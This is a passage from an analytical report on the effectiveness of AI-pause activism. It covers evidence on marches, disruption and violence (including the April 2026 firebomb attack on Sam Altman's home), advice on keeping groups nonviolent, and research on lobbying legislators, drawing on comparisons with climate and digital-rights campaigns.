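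The dry counties had bigger rallies, and more than a year later they also had stronger local Tea Party groups and more Republican votes in the 2010 congressional elections. Each additional protester led to an estimated 7 to 14 additional Republican votes. Members of Congress from districts with larger rallies also voted more conservatively.

A two-hour rally can't easily change that many votes by itself. More probably, people met at the rally, joined a local group and spent the next year persuading their neighbors. An AI group that marches without collecting anyone's phone number misses most of this benefit. Pull The Plug planned two events around its December march that gave strangers a reason to talk to each other. It invited supporters to make placards over a free meal three days before the march, and scheduled a people's assembly for the hour the march was due to end.

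German research on the school strikes for climate suggests the same. Marc Fabel and colleagues used mobile-phone data and records of almost 4,000 climate protests in 2019 to estimate how many people from each county took part. The Green Party's vote grew more in counties where more people had taken part, although most strikers were too young to vote. The researchers found signs that children had changed their parents' minds, that Green politicians posted more about the climate, and that local newspapers covered it more.

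In a 2024 paper, Johannes Brehm and Henri Gruhl found that major climate protests had a small effect on attitudes. They used a German survey that questions the same people repeatedly, and compared answers from just before and just after the protests. Concern about climate change rose by an average of 1.2 percentage points. It didn't fall significantly in any group they examined, even though some of the protests involved civil disobedience.

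Germans who were moved by the strikes could vote Green, and Americans who liked the Tea Party could vote Republican. AI groups have no allied party and mostly don't want one, so sympathetic voters may not know how to vote unless a group tells them which local candidates have promised to act.

Protests about AI have sometimes won quickly. In 2020, British students forced the government to withdraw an algorithm that had lowered many of their exam grades. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) cites this success in an analysis of 43 disputes over AI systems, which found that victories were often partial, limited or reversible. It helped when people could point to a concrete harm and to whoever had caused it, and when they had allies and publicity. The students could point to the wrong grades they had been given, but campaigners against superintelligence don't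 have a comparable harm to point to yet. The study covers only well-documented cases, so it can't tell us how often protest works.

### The 3.5 percent figure

Activists often say that a movement wins once 3.5% of the population joins it, a figure that comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or create a new state. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later noticed that every campaign in the data that had at least 3.5% of the population actively taking part at its peak had succeeded.

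In a 2020 paper, Chenoweth added two exceptions, the uprisings in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain beginning in 2011, and warned against treating the figure as a law. Most successful campaigns won with fewer people. Few campaigns of any kind reached the figure, so the rule depends on a small number of cases. People also tend to join when a government already looks likely to fall, and then the large turnout is partly a result of the coming victory.

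Withdrawing cooperation is also less suited to winning a policy than to removing a dictator. A dictator falls when soldiers, officials and workers stop obeying, but a pause on AI needs officials to write the rules, inspect data centers and negotiate with other countries. And protesters in London can't withdraw cooperation from the Chinese government, because it doesn't rely on them.

The 1983 march in The Hague drew more than 3.5% of the Dutch population, but two years later the government agreed to host the cruise missiles the marchers opposed. The missiles never arrived because of the 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. Police estimated that at least 750,000 people marched in London against invading Iraq in February 2003, and Britain joined the invasion five weeks later.

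In Britain, 3.5% of the population is about 2.4 million people, and in the United States it is about 12 million. The largest AI march so far had about 1,000. Organizers who announce 3.5% as their target make their volunteers likely to feel they are failing, even though a few hundred determined voters in the right district might change a legislator's mind.

### Whether disruption helps

Small groups are tempted to disrupt things because reporters ignore small marches, but the disruption may make people angry at everyone with similar aims. A more extreme group can increase or decrease support for moderate ones, which sociologists call the radical flank effect.

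Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. In two online experiments published in 2022, with 2,772 people in total, participants read about a moderate group campaigning for animal rights or against climate change. Some also read about a second group in the same movement. When the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property, people supported the moderate group more. A radical agenda without radical tactics didn't have this effect. The moderate group looked more reasonable beside the radical one, and participants identified with it more.

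A real protest later gave a similar result. In November 2022, supporters of the British climate group Just Stop Oil climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic on four days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues, among them Simpson, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies didn't change. The survey had no comparison group, and a United Nations climate summit took place at the same time, so the protest may not have caused all of the 2.6-point rise.

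Disruption did much worse in other experiments. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that blocking highways or vandalizing property reduced support for the movement that did it, because people felt they had less in common with the activists. This held even for people who shared the movement's aims. The activists also got more attention, which creates the dilemma in the title.

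These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different things. Disruption tends to make people dislike whoever causes it, but it can make a separate, calmer group look better by comparison. It may not bring the policy any closer, and in the M25 survey it apparently didn't, at least within a few weeks.

There is clearer evidence that violence reduces support. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza compared people who were polled just before and just after a riot in Barcelona in 2016, and found that support for the 15-M protest movement was 12 points lower in the second group. The political scientist Omar Wasow studied Black protest in the United States in the 1960s, and found that white voters near nonviolent protests moved toward the Democrats by about 2 points. He used rainfall to estimate the effect of the riots that followed Martin Luther King's murder in April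 1968, and concluded that they moved white voters toward the Republicans, perhaps by enough to decide that year's presidential election.

AI groups shouldn't count on benefiting from a radical flank, because people can prefer the calmer of two groups only if they can tell them apart. Few people would have confused Just Stop Oil with Friends of the Earth, which was fifty years old in 2022. PauseAI and Stop AI are new and have similar names, a problem that Fortune noted in April 2026 when both had to answer for a violent attack.

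Disruption also harms the activists themselves. Courts sentenced five people who had planned the M25 action to four or five years in prison, though an appeal court later shortened the sentences. Activists in prison can't coach new chapter leaders or visit their members of parliament.

### The marches so far

Nearly all AI protests have been legal and peaceful. Mills reported that London's police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon on December 5. Turnout has varied widely. In May, a jury ruled on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI with reporters from around the world outside the courthouse. Ruwitch (2026), reporting for NPR, saw about half a dozen people waving anti-AI posters behind the lawyers.

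| Date (2026) | Place | Organizers | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | London, King's Cross | PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug | About 300, or 500 | PauseAI UK, and Pull the Plug |
| March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200 | Press reports |
| May 18 | Courthouse, Musk v. Altman | Not named | About six | Ruwitch |
| September | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen | Local reporter |
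| October 20 | 50 US cities and campuses | Irreplaceable and partners | About two dozen at OpenAI; no national total | KQED |
| November 21 | London, BBC to Downing Street | PauseAI UK | Around 1,000, or "hundreds" | Mills, and Anadolu Ajansı |
| December 5 | London, BBC to Downing Street | Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | Hundreds | Mills |

The two counts for February differ by two-thirds, although both organizers were there. People arrive late, leave early and keep moving, and PauseAI UK's figures are usually the largest number present at one time. Nobody could see the whole February march at once. The November figure of 1,000 may come from PauseAI itself, and "hundreds" could mean almost any number below that, so the two reports don't necessarily disagree.

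A group can count a march more accurately with two volunteers. They stand at a narrow point on the route, and each uses a hand counter to count everyone who passes. If their totals are close, the group can publish the average and explain the method. Reporters will trust the group's next count more. It may also help with politicians, who seem to care about size but are used to discounting what organizers tell them.

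If the two dozen people at OpenAI were a typical turnout for the October walkout, about 1,200 people took part across 50 places. That would be a small national turnout, but it might have made the local news in many more congressional districts than a single march of 1,200 in Washington. San Francisco may not be typical, though, since so many of its residents work for AI companies or have friends who do.

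London has had the largest marches, which PauseAI UK attributes partly to the number of AI safety researchers and organizations there. The November marchers asked for something that already had official backing. Anadolu Ajansı reports that a parliamentary human rights committee had called for an AI law and an independent regulator. Citing the committee's report makes it easier for a cautious politician to support the marchers' demand.

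### Blockades, trials and hunger strikes

Stop AI grew out of an argument about breaking the law. Its founders, Guido Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner, had been involved in PauseAI but wanted to use civil disobedience. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Fortune that she "kicked them out". They started Stop AI in 2024 and began blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

On February 22, 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and refused to move, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026). That November, someone from their defense team handed Sam Altman a subpoena while he was being interviewed on a theater stage. Stop AI hoped that a trial would make a jury of ordinary people consider whether AI might cause human extinction.

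In June 2026 a jury convicted one of the protesters, 68-year-old Wynd Kaufmyn. Local News Matters' *Jury finds woman guilty in protest that blocked access to OpenAI headquarters* (2026) lists the offenses as interfering with a business, trespassing to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse during a riot. San Francisco District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters can endanger public safety "as a means to an end". Kaufmyn went to jail that August. Another AI protester, Reichstadter, had already spent time in the county jail in December 2025 for allegedly ignoring a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

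Blocking one door therefore took up about eighteen months of Kaufmyn's life. Stop AI got national coverage of the subpoena and some sympathy for a jailed 68-year-old woman, but there is no sign that the blockade slowed OpenAI down. Someone considering a blockade could ask what the public will see. When Black students sat at segregated lunch counters in 1960, the law they broke was the injustice they were protesting, and anyone watching could understand that. With a padlocked office door, the public mostly sees that the people inside can't get out, which makes it easy for a prosecutor to talk about safety.

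Hunger strikes avoid that problem, since they harm only the striker. In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters that lasted about a month. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet also went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. On medical advice, Trazzi ended his strike after about a week, and Sheremet ended his after a little over two weeks. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, to promise publicly to stop building more powerful models if the other companies did.

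Four months later, Hassabis said he would be open to a pause on roughly those terms. The strike may have helped by raising the question publicly, but he could have given the same answer without it, and he made no binding promise. Stop the AI Race made the same demand at marches, which are probably a better way to press it than a strike.

The best-known hunger strikes took place in prisons, where the authorities were legally responsible for keeping the strikers alive and had to choose between giving in, force-feeding them and letting them die. A company has no such duty to a hunger striker outside its office, so it can wait. A strike also has few ways to end well, because a striker who stops early may feel she has failed, and the next one may feel he has to last longer. Anyone who goes ahead needs a doctor, a set end date, and a friend with permission to call it off. Eating again after a long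 fast can also be dangerous and needs medical supervision.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Prosecutors say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and told security guards he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. They also say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

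He had been in contact with both groups. PauseAI told Fortune that he had joined its public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." On Stop AI's forum he introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he never posted there again. Both groups condemned the attack, and each said he had never been a member.

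At the first hearing, his public defender said he had been in "an acute mental health crisis" and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* reported. He also faces federal charges. In June police were looking for a young woman they thought might have helped him, who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19.

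The attack immediately set back activists who had nothing to do with it. Elmore was flying to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed, reporters wanted to talk about the firebomb.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of these groups, told Fortune that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody mentions violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He thinks ignoring the groups that want regulation can breed resentment, though he doesn't blame those groups for other people's violence.

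Weiss-Blatt's argument is plausible, but the case of one man who may have been psychotic is poor evidence for it. Doctors and climate scientists also have to tell people frightening things. The groups can control what a frightened person hears next. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made nonviolent organizing more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Organizing may do that for someone who is desperate and lonely, but it probably wouldn't have helped much with psychosis.

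An earlier scare came in November 2025, when Kirchner allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. When he disappeared, members feared he might attack OpenAI, so they warned the company and the police. OpenAI told employees at its headquarters to shelter in place. No attack came, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026. Luccioni and LaCroix report that activists elsewhere threw acid-filled balloons at a data center under construction in Amsterdam and vandalized Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal.

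### Keeping a group nonviolent

Every group should publish a nonviolence pledge before any attack happens, because a statement written afterward is unlikely to convince people. It can be half a page long. It should rule out hurting people, threatening them, carrying weapons, and going to anyone's home. It should also say whether the group accepts property damage and peaceful lawbreaking, since people who call themselves nonviolent disagree about both. PauseAI rejects lawbreaking, while Stop AI has made peaceful lawbreaking central to its campaign. Volunteers can sign the pledge when they join, and partners can sign it before a joint march.

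The nonviolence pledge has to cover language too. A speaker can say that a company's plans could kill everyone and that its chief executive has broken his promises. But if she calls him a murderer, some listeners may wonder whether peaceful tactics like petitions are enough to stop him.

Public forums need moderators who know what to look for. Elmore pointed out that the suspect had posted on a public server, separate from the channels PauseAI US uses for organizing, and had gone no further toward joining. Keeping public and organizing channels separate is sensible. A public forum should have at least two moderators, so that one can cover while the other sleeps, and they should save a copy of a worrying message before deleting it.

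The exchange on Stop AI's forum shows the limit of simply banning talk of violence. The moderator answered the newcomer correctly, and the forum stayed free of such talk. But his question about whether he could discuss violence may itself have been a warning sign. The moderator could have taken two minutes to ask him privately why he wanted to know. That might well have changed nothing, and moderators see plenty of odd questions from harmless people. PauseAI's moderators had an even weaker warning, a message saying it was time to act, which hundreds of peaceful activists could have written.

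Before a march, organizers should hold a short briefing, and repeat the main points at the start for people who missed it. Everyone needs to know the demand, the route, who speaks to the police and who speaks to reporters. Stewards in visible vests should practice what to do when someone shouts in their face, so that no one is photographed shouting back. Civil rights groups rehearsed this for hours before sit-ins, with volunteers playing the hecklers. One person should have the authority to end the event early.

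Civil disobedience needs much more preparation. A lawyer should tell each participant what charges they could face, that a trial could come a year or more later, and how a conviction might affect their job or visa. Each participant should then decide alone, and be able to decline without embarrassment. The group should assign people to wait outside the police station for anyone arrested, look after their pets and attend court with them. It should also keep fire exits clear, which is difficult if protesters chain the front door.

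Organizers struggle most with how to respond when a member talks about violence. Much of this talk is despair or a bad joke. Someone who knows the member should ask him plainly, that same day, what he meant and whether he has thought about hurting anyone, including himself. If he is frightened or exhausted, he needs company and perhaps a doctor. If he is arguing that the movement should turn to violence, he should lose his role and his access to the group's channels, however useful he has been. Removing anyone who argues for violence also protects the group from infiltrators who want to get its members arrested.

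If a volunteer talking about violence names a target, a weapon or a date, the organizer should call the police and warn the target at once, without investigating first or waiting for a committee to meet. Attackers often tell someone beforehand. When the US Secret Service and the Department of Education studied 37 school attacks, they found that in about four out of five, at least one other person had known of the attacker's plans or thoughts. School attackers are a different group, but someone might also reveal such plans on a volunteer chat server. Many activists distrust the police, with reason, and dread reporting a friend who turns out to have been venting. Stop AI's members still called the police about Kirchner, even though it led to headlines about their own co-founder.

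Expelling someone can also cut him off from the last people who would notice if he got worse. One person outside the group's leadership, ideally a friend or relative, should stay in touch with him if it is safe. The group should tell its other chapters whom it has removed and why, so that he can't just join another one. It should also have a spokesperson ready in case of an attack, with the pledge, the dates of any contact with the attacker and a sentence of sympathy for the victim, since a reporter may call before the group has heard the news.

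## Turning volunteers into pressure on lawmakers

Nearly every AI group asks its supporters to write to, phone or visit their legislators. Ordinary campaigns can't show whether this changes votes, because organizers concentrate on legislators they think they can win over, and some of those would have voted yes anyway. Two American experiments avoided this problem by randomly choosing which legislators would hear from voters.

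### Two experiments on state legislators

In 2011 a coalition in Michigan was campaigning for Matt's Safe School Law, which would require every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. The coalition let two researchers at Michigan State University randomly divide the state's 148 legislators into four groups. The campaign aimed for 22 calls to each legislator in the first group, 33 in the second, 65 in the third and none in the fourth. Callers phoned people at home, told them about the teenager the bill was named after, and offered to connect them to their legislator on the spot (Bergan and Cole, 2014, *Call Your Legislator*).

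*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) found that state legislators in the groups that got calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22. The paper suggests that state legislators hear so little from voters on most issues that a handful of calls is enough to influence their votes.

An earlier study in New Hampshire found an even larger effect. Supporters of smoke-free workplaces emailed some legislators and not others, and the emails raised support on critical votes by an estimated 20 points, according to Bergan (2023), in *Seeking Policy Impact?*. Magee (2020), in *Experiments in Advocacy*, reports that the study covered 120 legislators, less than a third of the state's 424. Each legislator who was emailed received only about three emails, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an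 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. That is a small number, but a member of the New Hampshire House represents only about 3,000 people.

The 20-point estimate is rough. If there were 60 legislators in each group, chance alone could easily have produced a 10-point gap, so the real effect may be much smaller. The Michigan bill passed by a wide margin, so the calls probably didn't determine whether it passed. Bullying was also a low-profile issue on which the parties had no fixed positions, and Bergan expects calls to matter less on prominent, divisive issues.

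Some AI bills still get little attention, so twenty calls about a state bill on reporting AI accidents might well stand out. Twenty calls to a member of Congress about a national pause probably wouldn't, since a typical congressional office was already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. *Writing Your Representatives* tries to extrapolate from the experiments to Congress and estimates that 19,000 messages would have a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote. But its model assumes that every message adds the same amount of pressure, whereas in Michigan the calls after the first 22 seem to have added nothing.

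### Form emails and personal ones

The best-known evidence on Congress comes from surveys of congressional staff. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (2017) draws on nearly 1,200 responses. In 2015, 94% of staff surveyed expected a constituent's visit to have at least some influence on an undecided lawmaker. PPG Buffalo's *Congressional Management Foundation Releases Report Outlining the Most Effective Ways* adds that 92% thought the same of individualized emails. But only 3% of staff said mass email campaigns had a lot of influence, according to the Congressional Management Foundation's *Advocacy Organizations Are Focusing on Ease and Efficiency When Lobbying Congress*.

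The 94% and 3% figures aren't directly comparable, because only the 94% includes everyone who answered "some". Staff also have a reason to say that voters matter, since few would tell a researcher that their boss ignores voters.

Their answers about what they lack are more believable. Ninety-one percent wanted information about how a bill would affect their district or state, and 9% said they often got it. Seventy-nine percent wanted personal stories from constituents, and 18% said they often got them. An AI chapter can find out how many people in the district work in call centers, or ask the local hospital what it would do if its AI tools failed. It can't give a local figure for human extinction, so it has to explain why this particular lawmaker should act on a general danger.

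Even so, form emails make up 70% to 90% of the messages members of Congress receive from constituents. When a researcher showed one association's organizer how little these emails achieve, he replied, "Yeah … but my boss likes to see numbers." In 2019, one large trade association instead sent no national appeal to its millions of members and trained 535 of them, one for every seat in Congress, to get to know their own lawmaker.

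Form emails can still help. The New Hampshire emails were probably form letters, and they seem to have worked because the inboxes were nearly empty. In a busy office, form emails mostly help staff notice that an issue exists.

Lawmakers also find reasons to ignore people who disagree with them. Bergan and two colleagues asked local American officials to judge an imaginary email about the minimum wage. Officials who disagreed with the email thought its writer understood less and was less sincere. If the writer cited a study, they thought she understood the issue better, and they didn't rate her lower on anything else. The experiment measured opinions of the writer rather than votes, but adding one good citation takes a volunteer very little effort.

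Getting supporters to write to lawmakers at all is hard. *Mobilising support when the stakes are high*, by Turnbull-Dugarte, Townsley and colleagues, reports a 2019 experiment with People's Vote, the main British campaign for a second referendum on leaving the European Union. The campaign had 119,362 supporters whose members of parliament (MPs) opposed a second referendum or hadn't voted for one, and it emailed a random four-fifths of them a link for writing to their MP. About 3.4% used it, compared with 0.1% of those who got no email. Telling people that the matter was urgent, or that their MP disagreed with them, made no difference on average. Even during a major political fight over Brexit, the emails produced only about 3,300 extra letters to 346 MPs, or fewer than ten each, and the second referendum was never held.

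### Who gets a meeting, and whom lawmakers believe

Constituents have an advantage in getting meetings with lawmakers. One scheduler for a member of the House of Representatives said, "Constituents from our district take top priority" (Roll Call, *Report Outlines Constituent Meeting Do's and Don'ts*, 2014).

Donors get more access to members of Congress than other constituents do. Magee describes an experiment in which an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Some requests said the visitors were local constituents and others said they were local campaign donors. Members of Congress and their senior aides were three to four times as likely to attend when the visitors were described as donors. Race also affects whether legislators respond. In a separate test, state legislators answered 60.5% of emails signed Jake Mueller and 55.3% of identical ones signed DeShawn Jackson.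 A volunteer who gets no reply should try again before concluding that the office isn't interested.

A meeting doesn't guarantee influence, even for experts. For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures and found that the lobbyists' briefings had no detectable effect on whether legislators publicly supported a bill. One lobbyist, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well, met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and explained bills to help veterans, but those legislators were no more likely to sponsor the bills. When an aide to the legislature's own Veterans' Caucus gave other legislators the same information, support rose by about 4 points.

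Three of these four experiments measured support by tweets, and few legislators tweeted about state budget items regardless of what they were sent. The veteran's experience is still discouraging for a movement that thinks lawmakers would act if someone explained the danger clearly. It suggests that an AI group should look for the aide other offices already trust, and help her. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which calls from an interest group's staff had no effect, while calls from constituents showed some sign of working.

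### Citizens' Climate Lobby

Citizens' Climate Lobby, an American group started in 2007, has built a movement of over 350 chapters around volunteers meeting lawmakers. Each member of Congress has a volunteer liaison from the group, who keeps up the relationship and works with local chapters. Volunteers learn to be respectful, to start by thanking the member for something, and to come back. The New Haven chapter knitted its congresswoman, Rosa DeLauro, a scarf whose colored stripes showed the world warming over her 82 years, according to the group's *Weekly Briefing* (2026). The group held more than 300 online meetings with congressional offices in one week of November 2025, according to *Grassroots climate advocates hold 300+ virtual lobby meetings with congressional offices* (2025). The following July, it sent more than 750 volunteers to over 400 meetings in Washington, as it reported in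 *750+ grassroots volunteers visit Capitol Hill in support of climate action* (2026).

For years, Citizens' Climate Lobby's volunteers asked mainly for a fee on fossil fuels, with the money going back to households. It took more than nine years before members of both parties introduced a bill, the Energy Innovation and Carbon Dividend Act, in November 2018. The group's *Energy Innovation Act Progress Page* lists 80 cosponsors by February 2020. The sponsor introduced the bill again in April 2021, this time without a Republican cosponsor, and the page lists 95 cosponsors in March 2022. It also lists over 3,000 endorsements that volunteers collected from prominent local people and 168 from towns, cities, counties and tribes.

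The timeline doesn't include a vote on the bill. Its 95 cosponsors were well short of the 218 votes needed to pass a bill in the House, and the major climate law that Democrats passed in August 2022 relied on subsidies rather than a carbon fee. We can't know how many cosponsors the bill would have had without the volunteers. But even with a friendly president and friendly majorities in both houses, a large, well-trained movement couldn't get a floor vote on its main demand.

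The group has since turned to requests that more members can accept, such as faster permits for power lines and the Fix Our Forests Act, which aims to reduce wildfires. *Our Fix Our Forests advocacy in 2025* (Tennant, 2025) reports that volunteers sent Congress 7,100 messages about wildfires in January 2025, and that the House then passed the bill by 279 votes to 141. The messages may have helped, but the House had already passed an earlier version the previous September. In August 2026 the Trump administration also backed the Senate version, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026). An administration hostile to most climate policy could back the bill because it speeds up environmental reviews, which suggests how far the group's request had moved from a carbon fee.

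In Canada the same idea did become law. CCL Canada's *H1 Report* (2026) calls its volunteers "key" to the country's carbon rebates, though that is the group's own judgment. The government has since abolished the rebates, and CCL Canada's *January to April 2026 Report* (2026) says the benefit the government now offers leaves many poor households worse off.

An AI group could copy the liaisons and the repeated meetings without much money, but it would find it harder to be as patient. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Our strategy for 2026 and beyond* (2026) now argues that lawmakers act on an issue when it seems important to people they listen to, feasible, and politically safe. A pause on AI may soon seem important to those people, but it is a long way from seeming feasible or politically safe, and campaigners who expect superintelligence by 2030 don't have nine years to find a sponsor.

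### The blackout of January 2012

Digital-rights groups have tried to build in days the kind of pressure on lawmakers that Citizens' Climate Lobby builds over years. Their most famous success was against two online piracy bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. The bills would have let the government and copyright owners go to court to cut off foreign websites from American payments and advertising. They had sponsors from both parties and the support of the film and music industries.

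On January 18, 2012, the English Wikipedia replaced its articles with a black page for 24 hours. Reddit closed for 12 hours, and Google covered its logo and linked to a petition. Fight for the Future, which helped coordinate the protest, counted more than 115,000 participating sites. Wikipedia said that 8 million people used its page to look up their representatives, and about 7 million signed Google's petition. Nobody knows how many of them then called Congress, but the traffic overwhelmed congressional switchboards and websites.

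According to a count by the news organization ProPublica, the number of members of Congress opposed to the bills rose from 31 to 101 in one day, while the number in favor fell from 80 to 65. Citizens' Climate Lobby, by comparison, took almost a year to go from 28 cosponsors to 95. Two days after the blackout, the leaders of both houses postponed the bills, and Congress never revived them.

The speed is a little misleading, since opponents had been campaigning against the bills for months. In November 2011, the blogging site Tumblr connected almost 88,000 calls from its users to Congress. Technology companies had lobbyists in Washington, and the White House criticized parts of the bills four days before the blackout. Members of Congress who already had doubts could use the protest as a reason to change their position.

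### Europe and net neutrality

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) was a treaty on copyright and fake goods that governments negotiated largely in private. The European Union and 22 of its members signed it in January 2012, and Poles began marching against it. Protests spread to about 200 European cities in February. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, suspended ratification and then said he had been wrong to support the treaty. In July the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39.

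The same methods failed in March 2019, when the Parliament passed a copyright law that many internet users feared would force websites to filter everything people uploaded. About 5 million people had signed a petition against it, and tens of thousands had marched in Germany. This time newspapers, musicians and film companies had organized in favor, so members who voted yes would get credit from those groups.

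Supporters of net neutrality needed a government rule to stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The public sent the Federal Communications Commission nearly 4 million comments, President Obama endorsed a strong version of the rule, and the commission adopted it by three votes to two in February 2015. A new president appointed a new chairman, and in December 2017 the commission repealed the rule, again by three votes to two. The commission restored the rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025.

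Volunteers had done what the campaign asked of them, but whether their net neutrality victory lasted depended on who won the next presidential election and later on how judges read an old law. Public comments had also lost much of their value. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments in the 2017 dispute were fake. Internet providers had paid for 8.5 million of them, and a college student who supported net neutrality had generated most of the rest. AI can now easily write a million different letters, so officials have even more reason to trust voters they have met more than letters.

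The victory lasted in California, whose own net neutrality law, passed in 2018, was still in force after the federal rule fell.

Europe's longest recent fight began in May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a law that opponents call Chat Control. It would let authorities order messaging services to search for images of child sexual abuse, even in encrypted messages. Security researchers warned that any such search would weaken everyone's privacy. In 2025 a Danish software engineer made a website that let people email all their representatives in a few clicks, and the emails flooded inboxes in Brussels. That October Germany refused to support compulsory scanning, so Denmark, which was leading the negotiations, withdrew the idea. In November the member governments agreed on a version that leaves scanning voluntary.

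Opponents had won their main point, though they still dislike parts of that text, including age checks that could make anonymous accounts difficult. Negotiations with the European Parliament over a permanent law continued into 2026, as did a separate dispute over the temporary rule that lets companies scan messages voluntarily. Supporters of compulsory scanning can propose it again whenever the politics change, so campaigners have to keep reading drafts.

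### Why it is easier to stop a law

A bill has to get through many stages to become law, and opponents need to stop it at only one. Suppose a bill has a 60% chance of surviving each of five stages, such as a committee, two chambers, a final compromise and a president's signature. Its chance of surviving all five is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so opponents have about a 92% chance of getting their way even if they do nothing.

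Opponents of a bill also don't have to agree on anything else. Libertarians, librarians and Google could all reject SOPA for different reasons, but they would have struggled to write a copyright law together. Supporters of an AI pause have to agree on which systems it covers, who inspects them and when it ends.

The digital-rights groups also had help that AI groups can't expect. SOPA threatened websites, so Google and Reddit gave the campaign free access to their users. Google is now one of the companies AI groups are trying to stop, so it is unlikely to promote a petition for a pause. The online creators behind Team Human are the closest substitute. They have enormous audiences, but a day without their videos wouldn't disrupt viewers' lives the way a day without Wikipedia disrupted students' work.

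After the protests ended, organizations with staff kept the gains. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had been defending internet users in court since 1990, and European Digital Rights, a network of national groups, had been following EU policy since 2002. Fight for the Future, only months old at the time of the blackout, kept in touch with the people who had signed up, called on them again over net neutrality, and now campaigns on AI. An AI chapter that joins a big online protest needs its own sign-up form so it can contact participants afterward.

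### AI groups in Parliament

PauseAI UK has done the most detailed parliamentary work of the volunteer groups. It proposed and helped organize a debate on AI safety in December 2025, sent a memo to every MP beforehand, and drafted parts of some speeches. Its director believes three MPs used its notes, and several of the MPs who spoke had signed its open letter to Google DeepMind. The debate took place in Westminster Hall, a second debating chamber where MPs discuss subjects without a binding vote. A minister has to reply, so a debate there can put the government's position on record, but it can't change the law.

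The group had already shown MPs a film about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that passed both houses of the state legislature in 2024 before the governor vetoed it. Two MPs, one member of the House of Lords and four or five parliamentary staff came. PauseAI UK first reported only that the event had informed members of both Houses of Parliament, and gave the attendance figures after a reader asked. A meeting of seven or eight people is worthwhile if one of them acts on it afterwards, so the group had no need to be vague about the turnout.

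It also wrote amendments to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, tabled one of them and later asked the group for ideas when he had the chance to question ministers. Ben Lake, who had used the group's notes in the debate, didn't table the amendment but kept answering the group's messages. This is real access for a group with around 20 regular behind-the-scenes volunteers. But any MP can table an amendment, and a government with a majority can defeat it. There is no sign that ministers have accepted this one.

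ControlAI has the backing of many more lawmakers, with over 125 in Britain and over 30 in Canada. They include Viscount Camrose, a former British minister for AI, and the former cabinet ministers Anneliese Dodds and John Whittingdale. ControlAI gives part of the credit to the thousands of messages its supporters sent. The messages can't explain all of the backing, since many of the British lawmakers sit in the House of Lords and have no constituents. The British backers are fewer than one in ten members of Parliament, which has 650 MPs and more than 700 lords. The lawmakers in both countries have endorsed a campaign statement, which is easier than voting against their own party on a bill.

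PauseAI US planned for each participant in its April 2026 lobbying conference to visit three congressional offices. The conference would end with a demonstration outside the Capitol, which the group expected to be its largest so far. Fifty people would hold at most 150 meetings, compared with over 400 on Citizens' Climate Lobby's day in July. PauseAI US invited participants to bring "our policy proposals" to every office. An aide can easily praise one of several proposals and forget the others, so volunteers would do better to bring a single bill.

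### State laws and election money

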